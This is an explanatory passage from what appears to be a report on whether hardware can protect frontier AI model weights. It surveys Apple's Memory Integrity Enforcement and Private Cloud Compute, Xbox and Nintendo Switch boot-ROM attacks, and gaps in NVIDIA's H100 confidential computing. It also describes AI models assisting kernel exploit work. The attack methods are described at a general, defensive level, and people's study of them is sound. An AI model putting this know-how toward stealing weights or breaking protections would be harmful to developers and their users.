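The 2024 GoFetch attack exploited another feature meant to save time. When data resembles a memory address, Apple's M-series chips may fetch the contents of that address in advance. ITPro reports that a malicious program can use this to extract encryption keys from another program running on the same group of processor cores. Apple can't remove this behaviour from chips it has already sold, because the behaviour is part of their design. An accelerator reserved for a single developer would be less exposed to this kind of attack.

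Operation Triangulation is the most troubling case for anyone who wants to protect weights. In June 2023 Kaspersky, the Russian security company, announced that someone had put spyware on its employees' iPhones. The attack arrived as an iMessage attachment and worked without any action by the owner. The attackers bypassed a hardware protection on the kernel's memory by writing to hardware registers, small control points on the chip, that Apple had never documented and its own software did not use. Kaspersky's researchers did not know what the registers were for, but guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory may have used them for testing.

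The attackers could make recordings and collect messages and the phone's location. They had to infect a phone again after it restarted, and Apple blocked the hardware route with a software update in July 2023. They never had to break the Secure Enclave, because an unlocked phone had already decrypted what they wanted. An attacker who took over the software on an accelerator would also find the weights already decrypted. The case also counts against relying on a secret chip design for protection, since the attackers somehow knew about a feature that outside researchers did not.

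### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple began evaluating a stronger defence as soon as it had finished pointer authentication. The result, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), shipped with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It builds on memory tagging, which was published in 2019 by Arm, the company that designs the instruction set Apple's chips use.

With tagging, the processor keeps a small hidden number, the tag, beside each piece of memory, and every address a program uses must contain the matching tag. When the operating system hands out a block of memory, it gives the block a different tag from its neighbours. If the program runs past the end of its block, the tags no longer match and the processor stops it. The operating system also changes the tag when it reuses a block, so an old address no longer works.

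Arm's tags have 4 bits and cover 16 bytes each, so tagging all of a device's memory would use about 3 per cent of it, much less than the authentication codes in the previous section. A 4-bit tag has only 16 possible values, which gives an attacker who guesses blindly a 1 in 16 chance of getting one tag right and a 1 in 256 chance of getting two unrelated tags right. A cryptographic key that short would be useless, but a tag can work because a wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record.

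Apple found Arm's first version too weak for this purpose. In one mode, the processor reported a mismatched tag only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. That version also did not check access to untagged memory. Apple worked with Arm on a revised specification, published in 2022, and adopted only the mode that stops the program immediately. It combined the tags with software that stores different types of data separately, a technique it had introduced in the kernel with iOS 15. The tags then had to cover only the smaller blocks that this software could not separate.

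From 2020 to 2025, an attack team inside Apple tried to defeat the system, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype chips. This let Apple correct the hardware before production, after which it could not be changed. The designers also prevented tags from affecting the processor's speculative execution, to avoid repeating the flaw in pointer authentication. According to Apple, researchers had used that kind of leak to bypass memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones. Google had offered tagging earlier, but users had to turn it on.

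Apple's team tried to rebuild real spyware attacks to work against MIE and could not restore any of them, even with new bugs. Apple was testing its own product, so the result deserves some caution. Apple also had to give up processor area, speed and memory for the protection. It does not give the cost of the work in its account. Calif, a security company, guessed "probably billions" but gave no calculation.

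### Calif's exploit of May 2026

Calif soon showed that an attacker could get past MIE, at least on a Mac. Calif says that its researcher Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April 2026 and that the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit targeted macOS 26.4.1 on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and MIE protecting the kernel. It started from an ordinary user account and gained root access, which gives full administrator control.

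Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the work. Calif says the model found them quickly because they were of familiar types, but that getting past a new protection still required human experts. Calif sells this kind of expertise, so it has a reason to make the combination of model and experts sound impressive. Still, less than a week is very little time for a small team to defeat a protection that Apple took about five years to build.

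Calif's result is limited to an attack on a Mac's kernel by someone who already had an account on the machine. Calif did not break the Secure Enclave or test whether the chip resists physical attack. MIE also remained effective against other bugs. Calif said that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof" and that the right pair of vulnerabilities could evade it. A defense that stops most attacks can still be worth having, but anyone guarding frontier weights also has to plan for the rest.

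Apple took almost three months to fix the two kernel bugs that the exploit used. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) confirmed in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6, and they published the details on 27 July. Some people had mistaken an unrelated fix in macOS 26.5 for this one. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* credits Calif with a kernel bug, but a Calif member wrote on Hacker News that the exploit used two different ones, which were still unpatched.

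Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* describes the two bugs as less serious than Calif does. It says that an app might use one to crash the system and the other to read kernel memory, and does not mention root access. Both descriptions can be correct, since each bug is much less dangerous on its own. Apple also credits five other people with reporting the first bug, so several researchers were evidently able to find it. The harder part was combining the two bugs into an attack that worked despite MIE.

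Calif then invited others to build their own exploit from the two published bugs. Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, gave the task to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. After five days, including 43 hours of active work, the agent reported that it could write to kernel memory, but it had not obtained root. It had found several direct routes to root blocked. For example, the system keeps users' credentials in memory that even the kernel can't ordinarily change, and pointer authentication protects other useful targets.

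This attempt is weak evidence about MIE in either direction. The agent worked mainly in a virtual machine, and it attributed its failure there partly to memory that held too little useful leftover data. It also started with the bugs that Calif had found, and it wrote the report on its own performance. The safer conclusion is that by August 2026 an openly available model could do much of the work, but in this case not all of it.

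Apple fixed 210 separate vulnerabilities in July 2026, up from 37 the month before, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026). The increase may be due more to better searching than to worse software.

### Private Cloud Compute

In June 2024 Apple announced that it would move part of this design into its data centres. Some requests to its AI features need models too large for a phone, so they go to a server, which has to decrypt them to answer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system (PCC) meant to keep those requests private even from Apple's own administrators.

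The servers use Apple's own chips, with the Secure Enclave and secure boot, and a cut-down operating system based on those of the iPhone and Mac. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add more while it is running. Apple left out the remote access and debugging tools that administrators normally use to repair a server. It also left out general-purpose logging, so only predefined measurements can leave the machine. The server deletes a request after answering it, and the Enclave generates a new storage key at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

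The user's phone enforces much of this. Before it sends a request, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. It asks for a list of available servers and receives a small subset of them.
2. It checks each server's certificate and attestation.
3. It compares the attested software with a public log, from which Apple can't remove an entry without detection.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

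Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when a relevant update became available, whichever came first. Researchers can run a version of it on an ordinary Mac and earn a bounty for finding serious flaws. An administrator could not record users' requests just by installing a new program on the server, because phones would not send requests to the server unless the program appeared in the log, where outsiders could later examine it.

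Unlike Intel and AMD, which excluded physical attacks from their threat models, Apple assumes that a capable attacker with access to a server might defeat some of its hardware protections and extract data in use. Apple tries to make this difficult by photographing the components in high resolution before sealing each server, fitting a tamper switch, and checking the machine again when it reaches the data centre. Several teams compare their records while an outside observer watches.

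If an attacker still gets through, Apple relies on a rule that nobody should be able to single out a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each request carries a one-time credential that does not identify the user. The part of the system that chooses the servers therefore can't link a request to a user.

In a hypothetical service with 10,000 servers, where the phone encrypts each request for 20 of them chosen at random, one compromised server could decrypt 0.2 per cent of requests (20 in 10,000). Someone who sent a thousand requests would have an 86 per cent chance of sending at least one that the server could decrypt if it received it (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86). The attacker would see scattered requests from many people but could not target a particular person, such as a journalist or a minister.

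None of this helps much to keep weights secret. Spreading users' requests over many servers limits how many an attacker can get from any one server. But every server that runs a model needs all or a large part of its weights, so an attacker can choose whichever server is easiest to reach. PCC's guarantees concern users' data. For the model, Apple promises only integrity, meaning that nobody can alter it unnoticed, which doesn't prevent theft.

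### What outside reviewers doubted

Trail of Bits called the design excellent by the standards of conventional security, but it wrote its review within days of the announcement and relied on Apple's description alone. Its most important objection was that Apple owns the keys behind the attestations, so users have to trust Apple not to falsely certify a server. The public log makes it harder to change the software secretly, and the outside observer makes false certification harder, but neither removes the need to trust Apple. An AI developer that used its own chips in its own building could accept this, since it would be trusting itself.

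The reviewers were also less confident about the graphics processors that run the model than about the rest of the server. Apple's had been used less for AI than NVIDIA's, so attackers had tested them less. Earlier that year, Trail of Bits had discovered LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read another's AI output from memory that the chip had failed to clear. The flaw affected Apple's M2 chip but not NVIDIA's chips. Much of PCC's software is written in Swift, a language that prevents most memory corruption, but the reviewers expected the code for the graphics processors to be in Metal, which does not. They also expected custom AI hardware to be difficult or even impossible for outsiders to examine, whatever software Apple published.

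These objections matter for the claim about Apple's competence. Apple had over a decade of experience protecting keys and phones, but less experience protecting the part of a chip that does AI arithmetic, which makes up most of an accelerator.

Meta and Google have also built such services. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp users. Like Apple's service, it uses an outside relay and a public record of its software. It runs protected virtual machines on AMD processors together with NVIDIA accelerators, so Meta could build it without designing a chip. However, the service has the same weakness as AMD's memory encryption against someone who can attach an interposer. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own TPUs but also includes protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

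All three designs have the same main parts, and Google's and Meta's appeared within a year and a half of Apple's. That suggests other large companies can adopt the architecture fairly quickly once someone has published it. The similarity is weaker evidence about the quality of the underlying hardware, since a service can have an excellent log and relay and still run on a chip that leaks data.

### What an AI chip maker could copy

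Apple's greatest advantage is probably its control of the chip, the operating system and software distribution. With Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), it could decide which memory its software would protect and design the processor for that amount of checking. Most AI chip makers sell to customers who choose their own servers and write their own programs. Google comes closest to Apple's position because it designs its TPUs and runs the machines and many of the models on them.

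A developer that serves a finished model could copy Apple's strict control of code without owning a chip company. It could list the few programs the servers need, refuse all others and remove remote access. In some ways this would be easier than on a phone, which has to open web pages, messages and attachments from strangers. Such strict control is less suited to research and training, where engineers change their code many times a day and need to look inside a machine when a run fails. Forbidding both would slow them down badly. PCC only answers requests, so Apple's experience with it doesn't show how to secure a training cluster to the same degree.

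Apple releases new iPhone chips every year, and the leading AI chip makers release new designs about as often. Frequent revisions help only if someone finds the flaws in time, and the checkm8 flaw lasted through six of Apple's revisions.

Constant testing by outside attackers would be harder to reproduce. Anyone can buy a used iPhone and spend months trying to break it, and governments, spyware companies and hobbyists have all had reasons to try. A data-centre accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and may need a special server, which means far fewer people have one. A manufacturer could offer bounties immediately, but it would also have to lend researchers the hardware. A virtual version like Apple's for PCC wouldn't be a substitute, because a simulated chip lacks the real one's electrical behaviour and may lack its design errors.

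Apple's way of testing MIE may be the easiest part to copy. A chip maker can hire people to attack a design while it is still a simulation, and give them the authority to change it before manufacture. This requires experienced staff and a willingness to give up some performance, but not an app store or a billion phones. It also takes time. Apple, which controlled everything from the processor to the apps, needed five years, and the first public defeat of MIE on a Mac came about eight months after the launch.

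## Game consoles: hardware built to resist its owner

A console maker has a harder job than Apple in one respect, because its attacker is the customer, who has the machine at home, can open it, and can keep trying for years. Console makers have a strong reason to resist, since they often sell the machine below cost and earn the money back on games. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the firmware company 3mdeb's notes on a talk by the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, gives Sega as an example of how piracy can threaten a console maker's survival.

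Consoles are therefore a good test of whether Apple is alone. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, the published summary of another version of the talk, says that hackers had modified every console before the Xbox One to run pirated games. He claimed that they had not managed to do this to the Xbox One, which Microsoft launched in 2013.

### Lessons from two earlier consoles

Hackers broke the first Xbox before either of its rivals, the PlayStation 2 and the GameCube, according to XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. The Xbox hid a secret start-up program in one of its chips but sent it to the processor unencrypted, over wires that simple custom hardware could read. How long a console stays secure also depends partly on how many capable people want to break it. XboxDevWiki's second explanation is that open-source hobbyists had less reason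 to attack the PlayStation 2, because Sony officially supported Linux on it.

Copetti's *Xbox 360* explains that Microsoft moved the security system inside the main processor for its next console, released in 2005. Each machine also had its own key. The hypervisor was unusually secure. A researcher who found a flaw in it after a long search writes in icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* that only one software bug was known before his, and that a compiler had probably introduced the earlier bug.

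Attackers got in by disturbing the hardware instead. In the reset glitch attack, they slowed the processor down and sent a brief pulse to its reset line during the start-up checks. Even though the code was correct, the pulse could make the processor execute it incorrectly and accept code it should have rejected. Many hobbyists had assumed that such an attack would be too difficult or expensive until one of them tried it.

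### The Xbox One's design

Tony Chen says he began working on Xbox security at Microsoft in 2011. The company developed the new console's main chip with AMD, and the team trusted only that chip. Chen says the design treated everything the chip read from flash storage, the hard drive and even main memory as potentially false. The team assumed the owner could attach equipment to every pin, but they trusted the inside of the chip because its circuits, made on a 28-nanometre process, were too small for the owner to alter at a reasonable price.

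According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make a modification cost its user more than the price of ten games, or about $600. Its designers knew that laboratory equipment for taking chips apart could defeat almost any protection, but they assumed that a games pirate would not spend thousands of dollars on it.

A small security processor inside the main chip runs secure boot and uses fuses to enforce a minimum software version. Each start-up stage can use only the keys it needs, and the hardware then blocks further access to them. Only the first start-up program can use the most sensitive key, which is global. When the console loads a game, the main chip decrypts it and re-encrypts it with a different key before storing it in memory, so an interposer on the memory wires captures only ciphertext.

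The design also limited how long an attacker could benefit from a flaw. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of a security conference talk, says that Microsoft signed and protected the kernel, hypervisor and firmware separately and changed the keys between versions. An attacker who broke one version could not automatically decrypt or run the next. The online service could also refuse consoles that had not installed a fix, which is a commercial use of remote attestation.

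The boot ROM, the first start-up program, was the exception, because Microsoft could not change it after manufacture. The company kept it small, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the executable code at about 19 kilobytes. In the Hacker News discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a commenter named mike_hearn says that Microsoft wrote this code itself instead of taking it from the chip supplier, and that researchers who recovered it with an electron microscope found no bugs.

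Attackers had broken the Xbox 360's security by glitching, so Microsoft prepared for it this time. The boot ROM pauses for random intervals, which makes it hard to aim a disturbance at a particular instruction. It checks whether the processor has skipped a step, and it confines parts of the start-up code to limited areas of memory so that a fault in one part should not expose the rest. Microsoft also disabled the signals that engineers normally use to follow a start-up.

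### How long the Xbox One held

By 2019, according to Chen, the Xbox One had gone nearly six years without piracy or cheating. He made the same claim for Sony's PlayStation 4, but a commenter in the Hacker News discussion says hackers broke that console long before they broke the Xbox One.

The Xbox One's root of trust then held until 2026, but some of what it protected was compromised earlier. The same discussion mentions a public exploit from before then, Collateral Damage. One of its developers writes that he would not call it a proper hack of the console, because it never reached the host operating system that controls the rest. But it gave access to decrypted games from the restricted part of the system, which he and his colleague had not expected, and other researchers used that access to copy the games.

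This matters more for AI than the later and more famous attack. Microsoft mainly wanted to control which code ran on the console, and it kept that control, whereas an AI developer mainly wants to keep a file secret. For an AI developer in Microsoft's position, the protection would have failed when the first decrypted copy left the machine, even though the boot ROM, hypervisor and signature checks all still worked.

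### The attack of 2026

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which gave him control of the original Xbox One from the boot ROM up. He briefly lowered the voltage to part of the chip twice during start-up. The first drop kept the chip from switching on its memory protection, and the second diverted the processor to data he had supplied.

Semiconductor Engineering estimates that each of the two disturbances worked about 1 per cent of the time once Gaasedelen had found good settings, so both worked in about 1 attempt in 10,000. Some press reports say one in a million. If an attempt took one second, the average wait would be just under three hours at 1 in 10,000 and eleven and a half days at one in a million. Finding the settings took far longer and required up to millions of restarts. Gaasedelen also had to build new instruments because he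 could not see what the chip was doing (Schneier, 2026, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*).

He could then run his own code on the security processor before it had checked any signature, decrypt every stage of the firmware and control the hypervisor. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* reports that the attack can also expose private keys. Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles, but it can still identify 2013 models through its online service and treat them with suspicion.

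The attack works only on that model and requires several hardware changes, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026). It does not work on the later Xbox One S or One X. *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, lists glitching protection, memory encryption and integrity checks among the One X's features. Microsoft apparently kept strengthening the design before anyone had publicly broken the first version. The lack of an attack on the newer models is weaker evidence of security, since researchers have had less time with them and the original was the obvious target.

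Microsoft's console boot ROM resisted public attack for over twelve years, which compares well with Apple's record. The checkm8 and usbliter8 attacks on Apple's boot ROMs worked without disturbing the chip's power supply. The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that only Apple can do such work, though it does not prove that Microsoft's engineers were better, because phones attract richer attackers than consoles do.

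AMD, whose server TEEs failed so often, helped build a console chip that resisted its owners for more than a decade. Microsoft treated the console's owner as the attacker from the beginning, controlled all the system software and accepted the overhead of encrypting memory to protect it from physical attacks. AMD's server business, by contrast, excludes interposer attacks from its threat model. What a customer asks a company to build may predict a chip's security better than the company's general reputation does.

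The skill also moved within Microsoft when Chen joined the Windows security team in 2014. Microsoft credits him with Pluton, a security processor for PCs. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to start an accelerator project, but it also suggests that such projects depend on a few experienced people.

### A mistake in the Nintendo Switch's chip

Nintendo bought the Switch console's main chip, the Tegra X1, from NVIDIA. In April 2018, a little over a year after the console went on sale, the researcher Katherine Temkin and her group ReSwitched published a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. Temkin reported in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the flaw compromised the entire root of trust and exposed secrets stored in the chip's fuses.

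The fault was an ordinary programming error. In a recovery mode meant for repairs, the chip did not properly limit how much data it accepted over USB, so a long message could overwrite the memory the boot ROM was using. An attacker needed the console, a computer and a cable. Linux Today's *Nvidia Tegra X1 Coldboot Vulnerability Lets Anyone Hack a Nintendo Switch* reports that a piece of wire was enough to reach the recovery mode, without opening the case. The attack required no precise timing or special instruments, and it worked before the chip had restricted access to anything.

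Nintendo could not repair consoles it had already sold. The factory can make small corrections to the chip's boot ROM, but it then burns a fuse that prevents any more. Temkin, quoted by Kotaku Australia, defended this restriction on the grounds that if a company could change the code after sale, anyone with a powerful enough exploit could also change it and get past secure boot permanently. A maker has to choose between a root of trust it can repair and one attackers can't rewrite. If it chooses the second, it has to find the mistakes before manufacture.

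New consoles were easier to fix because Nintendo could use the factory corrections, or wait for a revised boot ROM or a different chip, the two options that Neowin's *Immutable Nvidia Tegra bootROM flaw opens door to Nintendo Switch exploits* describes. Switches built later do not have the flaw, but it is permanent in every affected console.

Softpedia's *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip* (2018) quotes Temkin as saying that the bug affected many Tegra devices besides the Switch. She published partly because another group, Team Xecuter, had announced plans to sell a product for modifying the console. So at least one group was ready to exploit Switches for money before most owners had heard of a flaw. A group that wanted to steal something more valuable would have had no reason to announce its plans.

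The case shows that NVIDIA once shipped an elementary mistake in the code that everything else depended on, and that neither its own reviews nor its customers' caught it in time. It is much weaker evidence about NVIDIA today. Researchers believed that the flaw was limited to Tegra chips made before the T186, also called the X2, which would mean NVIDIA had already avoided it in newer designs. Tegra processors are also a separate product line from the company's data-centre accelerators. A participant in the Hacker News discussion says that the chip in the Switch 2, also from NVIDIA, runs two copies of its most sensitive processors in step to detect glitches, which make their results differ. If so, NVIDIA now defends this chip against much harder attacks than the one that broke the first Switch.

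### The price of an attack

Microsoft's $600 target can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose a seller of illegal modifications spends *F* on research once, then *c* on parts and labour for each console. If each of *n* customers will pay up to *v*, the business makes money when

*n*(*v* − *c*) > *F*

If *c* is greater than *v*, the seller can never recover the cost of the research, however many customers there are. If *c* is less than *v*, expensive research only delays the attack until there are enough customers to cover it. With *v* at $600 and *c* at $50 per console, a seller who spent $1 million on research would break even at 1,819 customers, a tiny share of the market for a successful console.

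Gaasedelen's research was difficult, but a cheap circuit board could probably repeat the result. mike_hearn thinks someone could sell such a device, although the console might take a while to start. The 2013 Xbox One may therefore no longer meet Microsoft's target. That hardly mattered by then, because Microsoft had stopped making the console years before and moved its customers to newer machines.

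The formula also explains why designers dislike a secret that all units share. Once an attacker extracts it from one console, copying it to the next costs almost nothing, so *c* falls close to zero. If every console has its own secret, the attacker has to repeat the extraction each time, and the maker can block a leaked key without harming other customers. Secret Network had neither advantage because it used a single master key.

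An AI developer can and should give every accelerator its own keys. A stolen disk would then be useless without the matching chip, and the developer could stop trusting a chip whose attestation key had leaked. But the servers running a model all use the same weights, so individual keys don't make a decrypted copy any less useful to a thief.

The thief also needs to succeed only once, so the condition becomes *v* > *F* + *c*, where *v* is much larger than for a console. A state that valued a frontier model's weights at $1 billion could rationally spend more than a million times Microsoft's target. It could buy the equipment that the Xbox One's designers assumed no pirate would pay for, and practise for years on openly bought chips. 3mdeb's notes on Chen's talk describe a group that bought several consoles, removed a chip's layers one by one and worked out where to drill to disable its protection.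 An AI developer should expect at least as much effort from an intelligence service.

Twelve years without a public break also overstates how much effort the console withstood, because few people may have been working on it for much of that time. Microsoft offered a developer mode that let owners run their own programs, which removed one of hobbyists' main reasons to attack consoles. Hobbyists also usually publish what they find, whereas a state that stole a model's weights would keep the method secret and use it again. An accelerator could therefore have no publicly known breaks even after a theft.

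Some differences favour the AI developer. A model probably loses much of its commercial value within a year or two, so the protection might not have to last twelve years. An attacker who can easily restart a console ten thousand times at home would find it hard to hide that many restarts on an accelerator in a guarded building, where other people expect the machine to be working. A developer that rents its machines does not have this second advantage against their operator. The operator is in much the same position as an Xbox owner, but with far more money and thousands of chips to practise on.

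## NVIDIA's AI chips: what confidential computing protects today

NVIDIA is the largest maker of AI accelerators. Since its Hopper generation, it has sold chips with a built-in TEE, the best known of which is the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) calls NVIDIA's confidential computing the first commercial system of its kind. The study, by IBM Research and Ohio State University, appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026 and is the most detailed outside account of how the system works.

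NVIDIA assumes that the attacker controls the server hosting the accelerator, including the server's operating system and firmware. The attacker may listen to the link between the main processor and the accelerator, try to install altered firmware, or pull the accelerator out of its slot. NVIDIA doesn't promise that the accelerator will keep working during such an attack, and its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

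### From power-on to a working session

Besides the circuits for AI arithmetic, an H100 contains several small processors and engines that handle security:

- The *Foundation Security Processor* starts first and checks the signatures on the software that the next processor will run.
- The *GPU System Processor* manages the chip and agrees on encryption keys with the customer's software.
- *SEC2* appears to set aside the protected part of the accelerator's memory and sign its attestation reports. It also erases memory that the customer has finished with.
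- The *copy engines* move data in and out of the accelerator and contain circuits for encrypting and decrypting it.

Secure boot runs through them in sequence. The Foundation Security Processor's boot ROM checks that processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate chip made by Microchip checks it too. NVIDIA ships the system processor's firmware with its drivers (the software that operates the accelerator from the main processor), so it can fix mistakes in that firmware. It cannot fix mistakes in a boot ROM, such as the one it made in the Nintendo Switch's chip.

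NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip's fuses at the factory. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs attestation reports. Different firmware therefore produces a different signing key, so an attacker who stole the key from a flawed version should not be able to use it to impersonate the next version.

The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the host's main processor, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. To verify the accelerator, the software traces the chip's certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate. It keeps its own copy of the root certificate so that a doctored driver can't substitute another. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then obtains a signed report containing 64 measurements and compares them with the reference values NVIDIA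 publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. If they match, the customer can start using the accelerator. Every part of this check depends on NVIDIA, much as users of Private Cloud Compute depend on Apple.

The virtual machine and the accelerator also agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 session keys. The copy engines account for 32 of them, because an H100 has eight such engines and each uses separate keys for the two directions of travel and for two levels of software privilege. According to the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the weights should then reach the accelerator like this:

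1. The virtual machine holds the decrypted weights in its own memory, which the main processor encrypts.
2. NVIDIA's software encrypts the weights with a session key and places the result in a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can read.
3. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. It checks that nobody has altered the data and decrypts it.
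4. The engine writes the weights into the protected region of the accelerator's memory, which the host can't access.

Each channel has counters that advance with every message, so if an attacker resends an old message, the counters don't match. One counter for each direction is enough because the messages arrive in order. NVIDIA therefore gets replay protection on this link without the integrity tree that random access to a large memory would require.

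### The tests on an H100

Gu and colleagues tested a server with two AMD EPYC processors and eight 80 GB H100s. Their host did not yet support confidential computing across several accelerators, so they assigned one H100 to each virtual machine. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's drivers and replaced an encryption library that the closed parts call to record what those parts did.

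One test covered the accelerator's control registers, which let a host administrator change settings and inspect the chip. The H100 exposes them as a 16 MB region, and the researchers read all of it 4 bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned a value. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, a few gave errors, and 1,042 returned something else. NVIDIA's firewall thus hides nearly everything, but outsiders cannot tell whether those 1,042 fields are harmless because NVIDIA does not document most of them.

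The researchers also found six paths by which data crosses between the virtual machine and the accelerator.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can still observe or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Management requests and replies | Message headers and queue positions, which an attacker could alter to repeat, drop or reorder requests |
| Transfers through the system processor | Small blocks of memory, up to 4,096 bytes in the test | Roughly how large a transfer was, from the time it took |
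| Fault reports | Records of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves at each new fault |
| Unified memory | Data and commands for memory shared between processor and accelerator | Queue positions and completion signals on the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders, and the completion signals, which an attacker could alter |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Weights, users' data and the programs that process them | Unknown, because the software is closed |

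The first five rows describe leaks of metadata, which is information about the traffic rather than its contents. An observer might learn when a model is busy or which kind of request the driver has sent. The possible interference is more serious. For example, a false completion signal might cause the driver to treat some of the accelerator's memory as erased when it was not. But commands on the scrubbing channel and on the set-up channel for unified memory carry signatures, so an attacker can't simply substitute new ones. Gu and colleagues also did not use any of these weaknesses to steal data. They conclude in their conference slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

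The last row matters most to an AI developer because it covers the route the weights usually take. The researchers saw NVIDIA's software collect the keys it would need to encrypt this traffic and call the encryption library. They inferred from this how the transfer works, but labelled the inference as speculation. They found no leak of weights, but could not show that the weights are always encrypted in transit. Earlier researchers had reconstructed models by listening to unprotected PCIe traffic, so a gap in the encryption could let an attacker do the same.

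This explains why Gu and colleagues complain so much about secrecy. NVIDIA publishes overviews for customers, while its patents contain more detail but are worded to cover as many designs as possible. NVIDIA's descriptions sometimes conflict. In a talk, its engineers said that the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, whereas in the patents SEC2 does. Either design could be safe, but outsiders can't check the product for mistakes if they can't establish which one it uses. The researchers also blame the age of the software. NVIDIA added encryption to a driver with many older ways of moving data, and each needed its own fix.

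### Where the protection stops

The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in its main memory. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of chips in the same package as the processor. Interposers like those that defeated Intel's and AMD's memory encryption need a socket or exposed wires, which HBM doesn't have. An attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny, closely spaced connections, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA relies on this difficulty instead of encrypting the memory.

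That is a reasonable defence against a technician with half an hour in the server room. It is less reassuring against a state, which could buy H100s and ruin as many as it needed to perfect the technique. The IBM and Ohio State study examined data paths and software but did not cover probing the package or disturbing the chip's voltage, so it does not help assess this threat.

The host's main processor is a much easier target than the accelerator, as TEE.fail showed. The protected virtual machine holds the weights before they reach the accelerator and has full authority to configure it, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need to attack NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA treats the PCIe link as untrusted, but only Intel's or AMD's technology protects the host memory that holds the weights before they cross it.

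A third gap affects models that need more than one accelerator, as every large model does. H100s in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-speed connection. NVIDIA later released a mode called Protected PCIe that lets one virtual machine use several H100s, but it encrypts only the traffic to and from the main processor. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to preserve speed. Accelerators that share a model send each other intermediate results, from which an observer could in principle recover some of the weights. Reading NVLink traffic would be hard because of the volume and speed of the data, but this obstacle is again physical rather than cryptographic.

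### Blackwell, Rubin and the cost in speed

NVIDIA meant Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to close some of these gaps. It planned to encrypt NVLink traffic and add a feature called Trusted I/O, which lets an approved accelerator read the protected virtual machine's memory directly. With Trusted I/O, circuits at each end of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic, so the software no longer has to encrypt each item and copy it through a staging buffer. This should be faster, and it should also be safer because a programmer can't forget to protect a data path if the hardware encrypts the whole link.

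The software has lagged behind the hardware. Gu and colleagues report, based on the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, that Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe link in February 2026, with more to follow in later versions. A customer's Blackwell accelerator may therefore have circuits for a protection that the rest of the machine can't yet use.

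NVIDIA announced the next generation, Rubin, in January 2026 and said that confidential computing would now cover a whole rack, including the links between accelerators and the company's own Vera main processor. If that works, an AI developer could stop depending on Intel and AMD for half of the protection, but would have to trust NVIDIA for all of it. The claim needs the kind of outside test that the H100 has had.

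Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that confidential computing reduced the throughput of language models on H100s by only 4 to 8 per cent. The loss shrank as they processed more requests together or gave the model longer inputs. This makes sense because encryption adds work only when data enters or leaves the H100, so its share of the total work falls as the chip does more arithmetic per transfer. Homomorphic encryption, by comparison, can slow a computation by a factor of 10,000.

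A developer that wanted the output of 10,000 H100s would need 10,417 of them to make up for a 4 per cent loss, or 10,870 for 8 per cent. At $30,000 each, the extra chips would cost between $12.5 million and $26 million, before electricity. That is a lot of money for a security feature, but small compared with the $300 million the developer is already spending on accelerators.

These figures don't include encrypted links between accelerators, and Chrapek and colleagues' tests on Intel processors suggest that such links can slow work considerably. Intel's TDX slowed a language model by about 5 to 11 per cent on one processor and by 12 to 24 per cent on two. Part of the difference came from encrypting and checking everything that passed between the processors. The rest came from drivers that could not keep data close to the processor using it, a problem that better software could reduce. Training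 a large model involves far more traffic between chips than serving a small one, so encryption could slow training more than the H100 results suggest.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

There is less public evidence about the two main alternatives to NVIDIA's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators. Google already uses TPUs in Private AI Compute. Amazon offers Trainium in its cloud, on servers built around Nitro, a set of chips and software that Amazon designed to keep its staff out of customers' machines.

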